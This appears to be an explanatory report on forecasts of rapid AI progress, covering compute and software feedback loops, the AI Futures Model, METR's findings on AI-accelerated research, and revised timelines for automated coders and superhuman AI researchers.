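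The number of chips could also grow. AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025, and Davidson and colleagues think its share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow 300,000 times as much computation with the same chip technology. Multiplying this production gain of about 10^5 by 10^13 from software and 10^6 from chip technology gives a possible 10^24-fold increase in effective compute.

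These limits say nothing about speed, which depends on how strongly the loops reinforce each other. Suppose AI does all the research on both algorithms and chips. Its research effort is then proportional to algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the speed of its chips, so an improvement in either helps it improve both. In a simple two-part version of Jones's model, the two returns add up, and progress accelerates if

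r for software + r for chips > 1

If r is 0.8 for software and 0.5 for chips, neither loop accelerates alone, but together they do. The equation leaves out the months or years that factories need to turn a new design into chips.

Halperin, Korinek and their co-authors extend this reasoning in their 2026 growth model to a network of research sectors that make each other more productive. Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Small contributions from many loops can together exceed this threshold, which helps explain how their simulation can produce an explosion after AI has automated only 5 percent of the work outside software research.

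Revenue gives a rough idea of how strong the economic loop might be. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. So if a company spent a fixed share of its revenue on training, and chip prices stayed the same, each 15-point gain would bring in enough revenue to pay for the next.

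That calculation is generous, because revenue also grew as customers learned to use AI and companies devoted more chips to serving them. The supply of chips and electricity is a tighter constraint. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. AI compute could grow faster than this 2.6-fold increase if chips became more efficient and AI used a larger share of the capacity. But a company whose revenue rises tenfold in a year may not be able to buy ten times as many chips, or get the electricity to run them.

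### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's later AI Futures Model replaces the scenario's timetable with equations that model the compute bottleneck differently from Forethought's simulation.

In the model, coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much progress each experiment brings. Better taste can therefore speed up research even when a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments. For example, if unlimited coding labour could only double the number of experiments, but an AI learned four times as much from each one, research would be eight times as fast.

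Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the model's authors, also think a top human researcher's taste is worth about four times as much as a median researcher's. The model lets AI taste improve beyond the human range as effective compute grows. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expects faster progress than Lifland after AI has automated coding mainly because he expects taste to improve more steeply. His median estimate for this slope is 3 on the model's scale, and Lifland's is 2.3.

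In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. METR's staff found no useful ideas when they asked AI models to design new tests, which requires taste and can't be checked automatically. If taste improves mainly where a computer can score it, the forecasting model probably overestimates how far taste can make up for a lack of chips.

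The model first has to predict when AI will automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make it 20 times as fast. That gives

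time to automated coder = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

or May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as one reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, the date would be November 2027.

Extrapolations from time horizons and from company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. The agreement is only modest evidence for those dates because he supplied the inputs for all three methods, though before calculating the results. The three authors' overall forecasts still varied widely.

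| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Such dates can be very sensitive to a single assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, one of which could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, which past data can hardly settle. METR's alternative has only eight parameters, which makes it easier to check, but it leaves out mechanisms that may matter.

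### The November forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this surprised them. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 percent.

They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

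Several simple extrapolations support the first forecast. Extending the recent rise in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027. Productivity reports from Anthropic's staff point to mid-2028. The group also reran its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's result, which gave a median of February 2027.

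That last date deserves less weight than the others. When a model gives an event less than a 4 percent chance and the event happens, the model may have the wrong structure. If so, keeping only the few simulated futures that match the data selects unusual parameter values that may just compensate for the error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, forecast progress was slower.

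Others drew similar conclusions from the same evidence. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that these forecasts tend to combine. He sees strong evidence that AI will fully automate research sooner than he had thought, and more moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A developer might reach full automation in 2027 and then find that r is below 1, in which case progress would not keep accelerating without more chips.

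Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything else. The AI Futures Model treats that broader ability as one more milestone that faster research will bring closer. People who expect slower progress think AI will need data from other fields, which research inside an AI company can't supply. Tadepalli argues that METR's report should not change their minds, because METR measured only the automation of AI research. The objection is strongest for work such as medicine, where new data may take years to collect, and weaker against the narrower claim that AI could become far better than people at AI research.

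### What forecasters expected before the acceleration

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. METR asked them for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would triple the pace. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

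Both groups doubted that physical compute would start growing much faster, and thought the fastest gains would come from improvements after pre-training. When asked to suppose that AI could beat people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18 percent, while the experts' estimate barely changed, to 20.5 percent. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected that by 2027.

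These figures are compatible with Forethought's higher estimate of 60 percent, which assumes that AI has already automated all research. If full automation were the only way to triple the pace, and did so 60 percent of the time, the experts' 20 percent would imply a one-in-three chance of full automation early enough to matter. But there were so few participants that one person could noticeably shift either median, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

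The tripling now looks more plausible. Multiplying the 1.9-fold speed-up that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 by METR's 1.4-fold figure for all developers since October 2025 gives about 2.7 times the pace of 2022 to 2024. The comparison is rough because the survey used effective compute and an earlier baseline. The faster pace would also have to last two years.

Some forecasts of AI's abilities have also proved too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. The median superforecaster's date was 2028, and the public's was 2037. If GPT-6 Astra completes its reported week-long tasks half the time, METR's curve with b set to 1 implies that it completes ten-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. On that reading, AI passed the eight-hour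 mark in 2026.

*AI 2027* initially erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to 75 percent in July. But by November, they and their colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster can therefore overestimate benchmark progress and company growth and still underestimate how soon AI will speed up research.

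Their 2026 revisions all moved the dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters moved their dates earlier again in August. At that point, Lifland still thought the group's older model had been too early in predicting a superhuman coder for December 2028. Three months later, he expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

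Forecasters' accuracy about the near term would not show who is right about the longer term. When Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups largely agreed about the next year's benchmark scores but disagreed about what would follow from them.
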